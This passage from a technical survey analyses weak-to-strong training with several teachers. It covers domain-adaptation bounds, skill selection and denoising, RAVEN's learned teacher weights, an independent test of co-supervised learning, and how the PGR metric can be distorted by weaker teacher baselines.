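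The specialists are artificial. AlexNet learned its features from true labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so even a specialist in 125 classes has features that help distinguish the other 875. Every image also falls within exactly one specialist's share at each level. Human expertise has gaps and overlaps, which would make routing harder, but human experts learn from different experiences, so they might have fewer weaknesses in common than eight classifiers with the same features.

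Both experiments use the same pair of models and train only a linear layer of the student. A student trained this way can't memorise wrong labels as easily as a large network that is fully fine-tuned, so bad routing may do less harm here. Liu and Alahi chose image recognition because it needs little computing power, and they leave open whether the results carry over to other kinds of task. In both experiments, the teachers' training images also come from the same dataset as the images they label. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when teachers label data from a different distribution than their training data, ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its weak teachers.

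## When specialists label only what they know

In co-supervised learning, every specialist labels every input, and the student's predictions determine which label counts. Specialists can also do some of this sorting themselves. If lawyers mostly answer questions about law and cryptographers mostly answer questions about cryptography, a student trained on all their answers learns mostly from people who know the subject, without a router. How well this works depends on how closely the specialists keep to what they know.

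### Why fixed weights fail

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, studied how to combine predictors from different sources. Each source i has a distribution D_i, where D_i(x) is the probability of input x, and a predictor h_i whose average error on that source is at most ε. The combined predictor has to work on a *target* distribution, a mixture of the sources in proportions that may be unknown. One motivation was speech recognition, where developers often keep the models for different domains but not the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings used to train them.

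An example with two inputs shows why one fixed weight per specialist can fail. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for input a and 0 for input b. Source A contains only a, and its specialist always answers 1. Source B contains only b, and its specialist always answers 0. Each specialist is always correct on its own source. Suppose the target is half a and half b, and the weights are z for A's specialist and 1 − z for B's. The weighted average is z on both inputs, so the error is 1 − z on a and z on b, and the mean error is 1/2 whatever z is. Rounding the average to 0 or 1 doesn't help, because both inputs still get the same answer.

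Mansour and colleagues instead weight each specialist by how likely its source is to produce the input:

h(x) = Σ_i [z_i D_i(x) / Σ_j z_j D_j(x)] h_i(x)

The z_i are fixed numbers that add up to 1. Source B never produces a, so A's specialist gets all the weight on a, and B's specialist gets all the weight on b. The error falls from 1/2 to 0.

The example is extreme because the two sources don't overlap. If every source produced the same inputs with the same frequencies, the D terms would cancel and leave only the fixed weights z_i. So weights that vary by input help less when the specialists' fields overlap, and Jeon and colleagues found that such weights didn't help in their experiments.

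### What the theorem guarantees

If the target's proportions are known, using them as the z_i keeps the combined error at most ε. On any input, the combination's error is at most the weighted average of the specialists' errors. The target produces x with probability Σ_j z_j D_j(x), which cancels the denominator in the weights when we average over the target. The bound is then the average of each specialist's error on its own source, weighted by that source's share of the target.

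With unknown proportions and equal z_i, the bound for k specialists is kε. Eight specialists with 2% error on their own domains could therefore have a combined error of up to 16%. For two specialists, the bound can nearly be reached when ε is small. Mansour and colleagues give a case where the error is 2ε − ε², or 9.75% when ε is 5%. The extra error can arise when specialists are given some weight on inputs that are rare in their own domains.

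The main theorem is stronger. For any fixed labelling function, a single choice of z keeps the error to at most ε, plus an arbitrarily small amount, on every mixture of the sources. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find a z that makes the error nearly the same on every source. By the earlier argument, the error is at most about ε on the mixture whose proportions are z. Since the errors on the sources are nearly equal, the error is at most about ε on each source, and so on every mixture.

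That z depends on the correct answers, which aren't available in weak supervision. But Mansour and colleagues prove that a single z works for every labelling on which each specialist is as accurate in its own domain as assumed, with an error bound of about 3ε. For the eight specialists with 2% error, the bound is about 6% instead of 16%.

These results need several assumptions:

- The measure of error is non-negative, bounded, continuous, symmetric and convex in the prediction. Absolute error on a bounded range qualifies. The 3ε result also needs the triangle inequality.
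- The target is a mixture of the sources, and the source distributions are known.
- An input has the same correct answer whichever source it comes from.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) replaces the single correct answer with a probability distribution over answers. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound for targets that aren't mixtures of the sources. In its simplest form, the bound grows with the largest ratio of an input's probability under the target to its probability under the closest mixture. If some kind of question is twice as common in the target as in that mixture, the bound doubles. If the target includes a kind of question that no source produces, there is no guarantee.

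Mansour and colleagues tested their rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with one specialist per category predicting star ratings. They estimated each D_i from unlabelled text with a simple model of word frequencies. On mixtures of two categories, the rule beat both specialists and the fixed average. But they gave the rule the true proportions of the target mixture, which is the easiest version of the problem.

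### A student that learns the weights from the pool

A student can learn these weights without anyone estimating D_i. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, study a model that learns from examples written by several experts. They write g(i|x) for the probability that an example with input x came from expert i. A student that fits the pool perfectly gives answer y the probability

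Σ_i g(i|x) f_i(y|x)

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i would answer y. If every expert contributes the same number of examples, Bayes' rule gives g(i|x) = D_i(x) / Σ_j D_j(x). This is the weight in the formula of Mansour and colleagues with equal z_i. If the experts contribute different numbers of examples, z_i is expert i's share of the pool.

So a student that fits the pooled labels exactly is the same as a distribution-weighted combination. The bounds also apply to the student, with error meaning the probability of a wrong label. The guarantee depends on each specialist's share of the pool. The student's error is at most ε if the pool has the same mix of specialists' examples as the target, but a pool with equal shares guarantees only an error of at most kε on an arbitrary target.

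Cortes and colleagues use the same equivalence in reverse. They train a classifier on unlabelled inputs to predict each input's source, and use its probabilities as the weights. This is easier than estimating the full distribution of inputs in each source, and it was more accurate in all their experiments.

### When the student beats both experts

Abreu and colleagues use the term *skill selection* for a student that outperforms every expert by learning from each mainly where that expert is good. Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected rewards on input x, for example their chances of being right. Because g(a|x) and g(b|x) add up to 1, one can rewrite the student's reward as

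g(a|x) r_a(x) + g(b|x) r_b(x) = ½ [r_a(x) + r_b(x)] + ½ [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] [g(a|x) − g(b|x)]

The first term is the plain average of the two experts. The second is half the product of the reward gap and the assignment gap, and it is positive when the better expert on x is also the more likely author. The better expert overall is at least as good as the average, so the student can beat both only if the second term is positive on average:

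E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over test inputs.

Suppose the test is half law and half cryptography. A lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other, so each scores 60% overall. If each writes 80% of the examples in their own field and the other writes the remaining 20%, the reward gap and the assignment gap (lawyer minus cryptographer) are both 0.6 in law and both −0.6 in cryptography, so their product is 0.36 in each field. The student scores 60% plus half of 36%, or 78%, which is higher than either teacher's score.

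The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose instead that the lawyer is right on 90% of law questions and 80% of cryptography questions, while the cryptographer is right on 20% of law questions and 90% of cryptography questions. With the same 80/20 split, the products are 0.42 and 0.06, which average 0.24. The condition holds, but the student scores 82%, below the lawyer's 85%. The student beats the better expert only if the average product exceeds the difference between the experts' overall scores, which is 0.30 here. If each expert labeled only questions in their own field, the average product would be 0.40 and the student would score 90%.

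Even fixed weights can satisfy the published condition. If the better expert writes 90% of the examples in every field, the average product is positive, but the student can't beat the better expert because its score lies between the two experts' scores.

A student can beat the experts without weak-to-strong generalization. In the first example, the student's 78% accuracy equals that of the pooled labels. The student beats each expert only because that expert's score includes questions from the other's field. Skill selection produces better labels, but this doesn't show whether a strong student can improve on them.

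### Selection and denoising

A pool of experts can also help through what Abreu and colleagues call *skill denoising*. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed experts who all see the same distribution of inputs. Because g(i|x) is then the same for every input, a student that samples from its learned probabilities gets the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. The student can do better than the best expert if it always gives its most likely answer, because this amounts to a majority vote, which can remove mistakes that differ from one expert to the next.

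Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess. Two models, one trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, each played at a rating of around 1500 when they nearly always chose their most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and the researchers suggest that those players' moves were too similar for the vote to help.

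Denoising can work for specialists too, if they guess at random outside their fields. Suppose eight specialists answer a question with 100 possible answers, and only one knows the field. The correct answer gets a probability of 1/8 + (7/8)/100, or about 13%, and each wrong answer gets less than 1%, so a student that picks the most likely answer gets it right. If the other seven share a misconception, though, they outvote the expert, as with the bird photograph earlier. Selection can still work, because it reduces how often those seven answer.

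The two effects can also combine. In the first law and cryptography example, suppose each expert always gives the same answer to the same question. The student then sees the matching expert's answer 80% of the time, so if it chooses the most common answer, it follows that expert on every question. This raises its accuracy from 78% to 90%.

### The knowledge-graph experiment

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with GPT-2, a small, older language model, on invented facts it couldn't have already learned. They took the structure of a real knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them) and gave the entities fictional names. The result had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters of roughly 11 facts each to serve as possible areas of expertise.

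Each simulated expert knew a fraction c of the facts, called its *coverage*, and held false beliefs in place of the rest. The researchers used coverages of 0.01 and 0.1, or about 545 and 5,450 facts. To write a training paragraph, an expert picked an entity and included each of its facts with probability

α s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that fact's cluster. At α = 0, experts write about everything regardless of what they know. At α = 1, they never write about a cluster in which they know nothing. The researchers varied α from 0.8 to 1 and trained GPT-2 for 10 passes through a million paragraphs. It became highly accurate when α was high and there were enough experts, even though each expert knew only a small part of the graph.

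The range of α looks narrow, but it makes a large difference. Suppose each expert knows some clusters perfectly and the others not at all. The fraction of its written statements that are true is then c / [c + (1 − c)(1 − α)], which gives these values:

| α | True statements at coverage 0.01 | True statements at coverage 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% |
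| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Narrow specialists must avoid writing about unfamiliar facts much more strictly than broad ones, because far more facts are unfamiliar to them. A specialist with coverage of 0.01 that writes about just 1% of the unfamiliar facts it meets still produces about as many false statements as true ones.

The number of experts matters because the student can only select from what at least one expert knows. If the experts' fields are independent, 100 experts with coverage of 0.01 each together know about 63% of the facts, and 500 know over 99%. With coverage of 0.1 each, 50 experts know over 99%.

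The experiment is an imperfect test of selection because a vote could also remove the simulated experts' mistakes. Abreu and colleagues motivate selection by noting that non-experts often share misconceptions, but they assign false beliefs to their simulated experts by random substitution, which scatters the mistakes. In their separate denoising experiment, 100 experts with coverage of only 0.2 produced a student with over 80% accuracy. If the non-experts all shared the same false belief about a fact, the true answer would be more common only if α exceeded about 0.99 at coverage of 0.01, or about 0.89 at coverage of 0.1.

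A pooled student can also combine facts from different experts, which no router can do. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model, with a billion parameters, questions that required one fact from each of two experts' fields. No expert could answer them, so a router had no right teacher to choose. The student got 34% right, compared with 20% for the better of two shortcuts based on which entities and relations tend to occur together. It got more than 60% right when it could write down the intermediate fact first.

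### Pooling labels or keeping specialists separate

Training one student on everything could also make it worse, if the sources interfere with each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compared a single model trained on pooled text with three separate specialists and a learned gate. The text came from Wikipedia, code and educational web pages, and both systems had about 20 million parameters. The gated specialists averaged a loss of 4.99 per token, against 5.13 for the single model (lower is better). When the researchers varied the data instead of the random starting point, the gap was larger (5.09 against 5.31), but the results also varied much more between runs.

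The theoretical argument for the gate is less convincing because it compares the gated system's error on the mixture as a whole with the single model's average error on the separate sources. For any model, including the gated one, the average error on the separate sources is at least as large as the error on the mixture. The experiment also gives the single model no advantage in size, whereas a strong student is by definition more capable than its teachers and may have less trouble learning from all of them at once.

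### Specialists who can decline

Human specialists can say that a question is outside their field. Suppose they all see the same questions, and specialist i answers question x with probability a_i(x). Then

g(i|x) = a_i(x) / Σ_j a_j(x)

A specialist who declines a question has no influence on its label. If the seven teachers who know nothing about birds decline to label the bird photograph, only the bird expert's label enters the pool. Unlike routing by agreement, abstention doesn't depend on the student's prediction, so a teacher can't be chosen because it agrees with the student's mistake.

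The routing threshold for a single generalist applies here too, with r as the share of labels that come from a matching specialist. That share depends on how often the matching specialist answers relative to everyone else. If a cautious cryptographer answers 10% of the cryptography questions and an overconfident lawyer answers 50% of them, only a sixth of the cryptography labels come from the cryptographer. If the cryptographer is right 90% of the time and the lawyer 30%, those labels are 40% accurate. Giving the lawyer a lower fixed weight would improve the cryptography labels but worsen the labels on law.

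The simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues avoid this problem because the formula for what they write uses their actual accuracy in each cluster. Real people have to judge their own competence, and those who share a misconception find it especially hard to notice. An organiser could test this judgement beforehand by giving specialists a few questions with known answers from other fields and seeing which ones they decline.

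If every specialist declines the hardest questions, the pool contains no labels for them, right or wrong. The theorem on mixtures and the analysis of skill selection both assume that test inputs also occur in the sources, so neither predicts how well the student will do on those questions.

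## RAVEN: learning one trust weight for each teacher

In RAVEN (Robust Adaptive Weighting), by Jeon and colleagues, the student learns a single trust weight for each teacher instead of choosing a teacher for each input. Most of their experiments use generalist teachers that differ only in the random seed used in training, so these experiments show how much a student can gain by learning which generalists to trust.

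### Teachers that label unfamiliar data

RAVEN is meant for distribution shift, where teachers label data unlike their training data, such as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon and colleagues tested ordinary weak-to-strong training under such a shift. They trained the teacher, AlexNet, on ImageNet and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, frost and noise. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher, which makes PGR negative.

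The shift also makes similar teachers perform differently. In the main image experiments, teachers for the same task had accuracies within about 2 percentage points of each other on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 6.6 points for iWildCam (animals photographed at new camera locations) and 5.2 points for Camelyon17 (tissue samples from a new hospital).

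*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also reports that changing only the random seed can substantially change performance on corrupted images. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models with 95% accuracy on familiar Camelyon17 data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on data from a new hospital. But *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark that includes these datasets, found an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, after excluding two datasets. The paper suggests that this may be because its models were trained on several domains and chosen using labelled data from a shifted domain. A weak supervisor normally has no such labels, so bad teachers are harder to screen out.

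### The loss and the training procedure

Let f_i(x)[k] be the probability that teacher i gives to class k on input x, and s(x)[k] the probability that the student gives. RAVEN's loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a weighted average of the teachers' soft labels:

L = −E[ Σ_k ( Σ_i θ_i f_i(x)[k] ) log s(x)[k] ]

where E is the average over training inputs and the weights θ_i add up to 1. An ordinary ensemble of M teachers fixes every θ_i at 1/M. RAVEN trains the weights together with the student, while the teachers stay frozen. In the image experiments, the student is a linear classifier on top of frozen DINO features.

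Training the weights creates a risk, because the weights determine the labels. The loss can fall because the labels have become easier for the student to match, even if they are no more accurate. Early in training, the weights could simply favour whichever teacher resembles the student's poor initial classifier. Jeon and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up:

1. Find the examples on which all the teachers give the same most likely label.
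2. Train the student on these examples alone with equal weights, for 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
3. Switch to all the examples. For each small batch, combine the teachers' labels using the current weights, then take one gradient step for the student and one for the weights.
4. Raise any weight below one millionth to that minimum, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and continue with the next batch.

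RAVEN's learning rates and warm-up length were chosen by the loss on held-out validation data. If that loss used true labels, tuning used a little information that a real weak supervisor would lack.

### Why the weights drift to the best teacher

The loss is linear in the weights, so one can rewrite it as

L = Σ_i θ_i C_i, where C_i = −E[ Σ_k f_i(x)[k] log s(x)[k] ]

C_i is low when the student gives high probability to teacher i's answers. For a fixed student, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the teacher with the lowest C_i. This is the teacher the student agrees with most, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

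Jeon and colleagues argue that the two usually coincide, given two assumptions:

- The teachers' average usually has the same top answer as the best teacher, which is also more accurate and confident than the average.
- Each teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class. The argument still works if only the best teacher does.

A student trained with equal weights learns to imitate the teachers' average. Under these assumptions, its predictions will be closer to the best teacher's than to any other teacher's, so the best teacher has the lowest C_i and gains weight. The labels then move towards the best teacher's, and so do the student's predictions. The argument relies on approximations throughout and depends most on the assumption about the average.

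Suppose three fully confident teachers label ten images as tumour or no tumour. Teacher A is wrong on one image, B on three others and C on another four, so the teachers disagree on eight images. A student that copies their average gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 on those eight images and 1 on the other two. A's loss is −ln(1/3), or 1.10, on the image it gets wrong, and −ln(2/3), or 0.41, on the seven where another teacher is wrong. Averaged over the ten images, C_i is 0.39 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.60 for C. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights from 0.333 each to 0.347, 0.331 and 0.322, so the most accurate teacher gains weight even though the update uses no true labels.

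The rescaling also favours a teacher that already has a larger weight. Suppose two teachers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the first now fits the student worse, with a loss of 1.0 against 0.5. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the weights to 0.79 and 0.195, and rescaling turns these into 0.802 and 0.198, so the first teacher gains weight despite its higher loss. A teacher loses weight only when its share of the summed losses exceeds its share of the weight. An early mistake can therefore be hard to reverse, which is another reason to start with a warm-up.

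### When most teachers share an error

The same mechanism can favour less accurate teachers. Suppose A is again wrong on one of the ten images (90% accuracy), but B and C are both wrong on the same four others (60% accuracy). The average gives the wrong answer a probability of 2/3 on those four images. If the student copies the average, C_i is 0.55 for A and 0.20 for B and C, so A loses weight even though it is the most accurate teacher.

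The warm-up may prevent this. In this example, the teachers agree on five images and are right on all of them. If the student can learn the real pattern from these, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the other five. Those five disputed images would then add 0.25 to A's average loss over all ten images and 0.67 to B's and C's, so A would gain weight. This works only if the student's pretrained features are good enough to generalise from the easy cases. The warm-up can't correct an error that all the teachers share, because it would teach the student that error too.

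Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on about 14% of questions.

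Scoring a small pool of annotators against its own consensus has a further problem, because each member helps to set that consensus. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates annotators, some of them adversarial, and weights each one by its agreement with the consensus. With three votes per item, the weights stayed almost equal and the result was the same as a majority vote. The adversarial annotators' median weight was 1.9 with three votes and fell to 0.4 with seven. RAVEN usually has three teachers too, but it compares them with the student, whose pretrained features give it information that isn't in the votes.

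### What each part contributes

Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN with three AlexNet teachers on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW, a set of satellite images in which the shift is over time. They added its parts one at a time. The values are PGR in percent, averaged over ten runs:

| | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher (naive) | 4.21 | 2.47 | −1.26 | 1.80 |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 9.73 | 17.13 | 4.31 | 10.39 |
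| Equal weights and warm-up | 10.11 | 17.24 | 4.67 | 10.67 |
| Learned weights, no warm-up | 14.79 | 17.32 | 10.74 | 14.28 |
| Learned weights and warm-up | 16.25 | 21.95 | 10.06 | 16.09 |

The largest improvement, 8.6 points, came from replacing one teacher with a plain average of three. Learned weights and the warm-up together added another 5.7 points. The warm-up made little difference with equal weights, which fits its purpose of protecting the learned weights. On Camelyon17, learned weights helped only with the warm-up, while on FMoW the warm-up made no clear difference.

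In ordinary accuracy, the full method averaged 52.0%, against 49.8% for equal weights and a ceiling of about 84%. This 2.2-point gain is smaller than RAVEN's run-to-run standard deviation on each of the three datasets, which was about 3 to 4 points. The ten runs also share many teachers, so they provide less independent evidence than ten runs with entirely new teachers would. But the full method beat equal weights on all three datasets, and the gains were larger on some text tasks. One such task used Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, with small Qwen2.5 language models as teachers and a larger one as the student. Learned weights raised accuracy on that task from 67.6% to 70.2%, close to the ceiling of 70.8%.

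### Finding the best teacher, and missing it

Jeon and colleagues used true labels to pick the teacher that was most accurate on the new data, then trained a student on that teacher alone. This oracle got an average PGR of 15.00, against RAVEN's 16.09. The oracle was slightly ahead on iWildCam and RAVEN on the other two datasets. Average accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, so the two are practically tied, but RAVEN needed no true labels to choose its weights.

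RAVEN can match this oracle because it doesn't have to use only one teacher. The student learns from all three during the warm-up and the early updates, and an average of several teachers can be better than any one of them. The oracle is therefore an upper limit only for schemes that pick one teacher for the whole dataset.

In most runs, the most accurate teacher had the highest weight by the end of training. In the runs where another teacher did, the teachers' accuracy varied more. On iWildCam, the standard deviation among the teachers was 9.8 points in those runs and 7.1 in the others. On Camelyon17, it was 6.9 points in those runs and 3.4 in the others. On FMoW, the most accurate teacher had the highest weight in every run.

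This is surprising, since the best teacher might be expected to be easiest to find when the teachers differ most. Perhaps these pools had one good teacher and two poor ones with similar errors, as in the example where A loses weight. The average would then be far from the best teacher, contrary to the first assumption. But a pool with two good teachers and one very poor one would also have a wide spread, and choosing the second-best teacher there would make little difference. We can't distinguish these cases using the standard deviations alone.

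### One weight per teacher or one per example

In the comparison most relevant to routing, each teacher had a separate weight on each example, so the student could rely on different teachers for different images. Average PGR fell to 11.73, from 16.09 with one weight per teacher. This does not necessarily contradict the theorem of Mansour and colleagues, which favours weights that vary by input, because that theorem is about specialists with known domains.

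Jeon and colleagues suggest that the larger set of weights is harder to optimise. With three teachers and 10,000 images, learning a separate weight for each teacher on each image means learning 30,000 weights instead of three. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out the same problem with human annotators in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*. Modelling errors by annotator and example requires very many parameters, but each annotator labels only a small part of the data.

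If the per-example version used the published settings, many of its weights may have barely moved from 1/3. Each weight belongs to one image and changes only when that image appears, once per pass through the data. With at most 100 passes and a learning rate of at most 0.001, a weight could move by only about 0.1 for each unit of loss, and by much less if the loss is averaged over a batch. On iWildCam and FMoW, the per-example version's PGR was 9.44 and 4.37, almost the same as with equal weights (9.73 and 4.31). On Camelyon17, however, it reached 21.39, close to the full method, so slow updates can't explain all of its results.

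Per-example weights also bring back the circularity of co-supervised learning, because each image's weight moves towards the teacher that agrees most with the student on that image. A single weight per teacher reflects agreement across the whole dataset, so a mistake on one image has little influence. However, per-example weights did best on Camelyon17, the only two-class task of the three, even though the circularity should be worst with two classes.

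Another version avoids the large number of separate weights by using a small network to set the teachers' weights, much like the gate in a mixture of experts. The network has about 2,300 parameters, which all images share, so every batch helps to train it. It reached 54.9% accuracy on iWildCam, 69.9% on Camelyon17 and 33.8% on FMoW, compared with 54.6%, 69.5% and 34.2% for fixed weights. The network seems to have trained without trouble, but it gained almost nothing from its extra flexibility. Harder optimisation may explain why per-example weights did worse than fixed ones, but it doesn't explain why the network did no better.

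A simpler explanation is that the teachers were not very specialised. The three shared an architecture and training data and differed only in random seed. If one teacher is best on nearly all images, the ideal router nearly always picks it, and a single weight per teacher can do almost as well.

Jeon and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They measured each teacher's accuracy at different iWildCam camera locations and found that different teachers did well at different locations. Choosing a teacher by location could therefore improve accuracy. For example, one teacher might be right on 60% of images from one camera and 40% from another, while a second teacher is right on 40% and 50%. If the cameras are equally common, using the better teacher for each camera gives 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for always using the first teacher.

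But some of these differences may be noise. With 50 images from a camera, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so equally good teachers would often rank in a different order by chance. Even if the differences are real, the student might not be able to detect them without true labels. The most useful missing number is the accuracy of an oracle that picks the best teacher for each camera, measured on images not used to choose the teacher. If this accuracy were barely higher than the best single teacher's, the lack of specialisation would be enough to explain the result.

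Trusting teachers to different degrees on each example can work when the signal is good. *Confidence-Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2022) weights teachers by how close they come to the true label on each example, and replacing these weights with a plain average lowered accuracy by 1.67 points. Confidence is a less reliable signal. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) combined two language models with different strengths. The best fixed weights gave an average score of 40.48, while three confidence-based schemes gave 39.81 to 40.21. The teachers in that study were stronger than the student, and the advantage of fixed weights depended on finding the right ones, since equal weights scored 40.29 and favouring the wrong teacher scored 38.76.

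Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, estimated how reliable each annotator was on each example without using true labels. Their simulated pool included narrow experts who were always right about one class of question and less reliable about the others. The method recovered the labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of up to 99.0, compared with 91.6 for an older method that used one score per annotator. But it also scored higher, 96.0 against 84.6, when the annotators differed only in overall accuracy. Much of its advantage therefore came from something other than specialisation, perhaps from the classifier it trained alongside the reliability estimates. Its results also depended on its starting point, with one version scoring 95.0 when it started from majority-vote labels and 98.3 when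 it started from better estimates.

Jeon and colleagues also tried RAVEN with specialists, using seven teachers trained on different camera locations, five on different hospitals and seven on different periods. Learned weights again beat equal weights, with an average PGR of 10.49 against 5.46. But RAVEN's student was more accurate on average when it learned from the same numbers of generalists (53.2%) than from specialists (51.2%). The specialists' student was slightly ahead on iWildCam, 2 points behind on Camelyon17 and nearly 6 points behind on FMoW. The specialists were at a disadvantage because the images came from domains that none of them had trained on, so even a perfect router would have had no matching specialist to choose.

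## How co-supervised learning fared in an independent test

Jeon and colleagues independently tested co-supervised learning by comparing it with RAVEN. On their main image datasets, co-supervised learning beat ordinary training on one teacher's labels but did no better than a plain average of three generalists. With other models and tasks, it often did worse than a single teacher.

### What changed in the adaptation

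Jeon and colleagues started from the released code and followed the DomainNet version, in which specialists cover different kinds of input rather than different classes. Their specialists cover different camera locations for iWildCam, hospitals for Camelyon17, time periods for FMoW and reviewers for the Amazon reviews. As in the original method, they start with a generalist and then select labels by their agreement with the student. Each later level uses specialists trained on half as many domains as those at the level before.

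Most of the image datasets have seven teachers, which fits levels of one, two and four. Camelyon17 has five because it has only three training hospitals. The text tasks have three teachers, presumably a generalist and two specialists, so the student makes only one choice, between the two specialists.

Jeon and colleagues don't mention the two consistency filters. They may have kept the simpler filter in the released code, but it would hardly matter on some tasks. A top-3 test accepts every label on Camelyon17, which has two classes, and rejects only the student's last choice when there are four possible answers. It could matter more for iWildCam's 182 species or FMoW's 62 kinds of land use. Liu and Alahi found that filtering helped in every setting they tried, so if Jeon and colleagues left it out, these two results may understate how well the method works.

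The specialists are also less suited to the task than on DomainNet, because none of them trained on the domains they label. In *WILDS*, FMoW's training images date from before 2013, and the teachers label images from 2013 to 2015. The specialist in the most recent period might be the best teacher for nearly all of these images, so the router would have little to decide. Splitting the Amazon reviewers in half may not produce specialists at all. If the two halves review similar products and rate them similarly, each teacher is a generalist with less training data.

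### Results on images

The table gives accuracy in percent. Only ImageNet has no distribution shift.

| | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average generalist teacher | 54.90 | 43.83 | 66.90 | 26.18 |
| Student of one teacher (naive) | 66.83 | 46.82 | 67.83 | 25.68 |
| Student of three generalists, equal weights | 67.11 | 49.38 | 72.18 | 27.54 |
| Co-supervised learning | 68.60 | 49.83 | 70.00 | 28.70 |
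| RAVEN, same number of teachers | 68.35 | 55.46 | 73.45 | 31.85 |
| Ceiling | 74.49 | 94.76 | 97.93 | 59.72 |

On ImageNet, co-supervised learning had the highest PGR of any method, at 69.54, against 68.60 for RAVEN and 60.97 for the naive baseline. Its gain of 8.6 points over the baseline is smaller than the 15 that Liu and Alahi reported, possibly because their teachers trained for one epoch and the teachers in this test trained for 20, so the specialists may have had less to add.

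Burns and colleagues' *auxiliary confidence loss*, a much simpler method, nearly matched co-supervised learning. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the label. With one teacher and no specialists, it reached a PGR of 68.12.

On the three shifted datasets, co-supervised learning averaged 49.51% accuracy, compared with 46.78% for the naive baseline and 49.70% for the plain ensemble. It scored slightly higher than the ensemble on iWildCam and FMoW but 2.2 points lower on Camelyon17. None of these differences is clear, because co-supervised learning's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points on FMoW. RAVEN's lead of 3 to 6 points on each dataset is more convincing, at least on iWildCam and Camelyon17.

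The ensemble had three teachers, while co-supervised learning had five or seven. Jeon and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a plain average of seven generalists. Averaging seven would probably work somewhat better than averaging three, since RAVEN's average PGR rose from 16.09 to 19.27 with the larger pools.

### How weaker teachers raise PGR

In PGR, the comparison with the ensemble comes out the other way. Co-supervised learning averaged 12.47 on the shifted datasets and the ensemble 10.39, even though the ensemble's student was slightly more accurate. This happens because Jeon and colleagues measure each method against the average accuracy of its own teachers:

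PGR = (student − teachers' average) / (ceiling − teachers' average)

Burns and colleagues defined PGR for one teacher, so there was only one possible baseline. With several teachers, a method can get a higher PGR by having worse ones.

FMoW shows this most clearly. Co-supervised learning reached 28.70% accuracy and a PGR of 13.24. RAVEN with three teachers reached 29.46%, which is higher, but its PGR was only 10.06. If s is the student's accuracy, c the ceiling and p the PGR as a fraction, the teachers' average must have been

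(s − pc) / (1 − p)

For co-supervised learning, the weak baseline implied by the PGR is (28.70 − 0.1324 × 59.72) / 0.8676, or about 24%. For RAVEN it is about 26%. If measured from RAVEN's baseline, the student trained by the specialists would have a PGR of about 8 instead of 13.

With the generalists in the table as the baseline for every method, the average PGRs on the shifted datasets are about 2 for naive training, 10 for co-supervised learning, 11 for the ensemble and 20 for RAVEN with the same number of teachers. These figures are approximate because Jeon and colleagues averaged over separate runs. The methods now rank in the same order as they do for accuracy.

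The distortion can be much larger when specialists divide up the classes. Suppose each of four specialists is right on 60% of images in its own quarter of the classes and never predicts a class outside it. Each then scores 15% on the whole test. With that baseline, a student with 50% accuracy and a ceiling of 75% has a PGR of (50 − 15) / (75 − 15), or 58%. If the baseline were a single generalist that scored 50%, the same student would have a PGR of zero. Liu and Alahi's code avoids this distortion by always using the generalist as the baseline.

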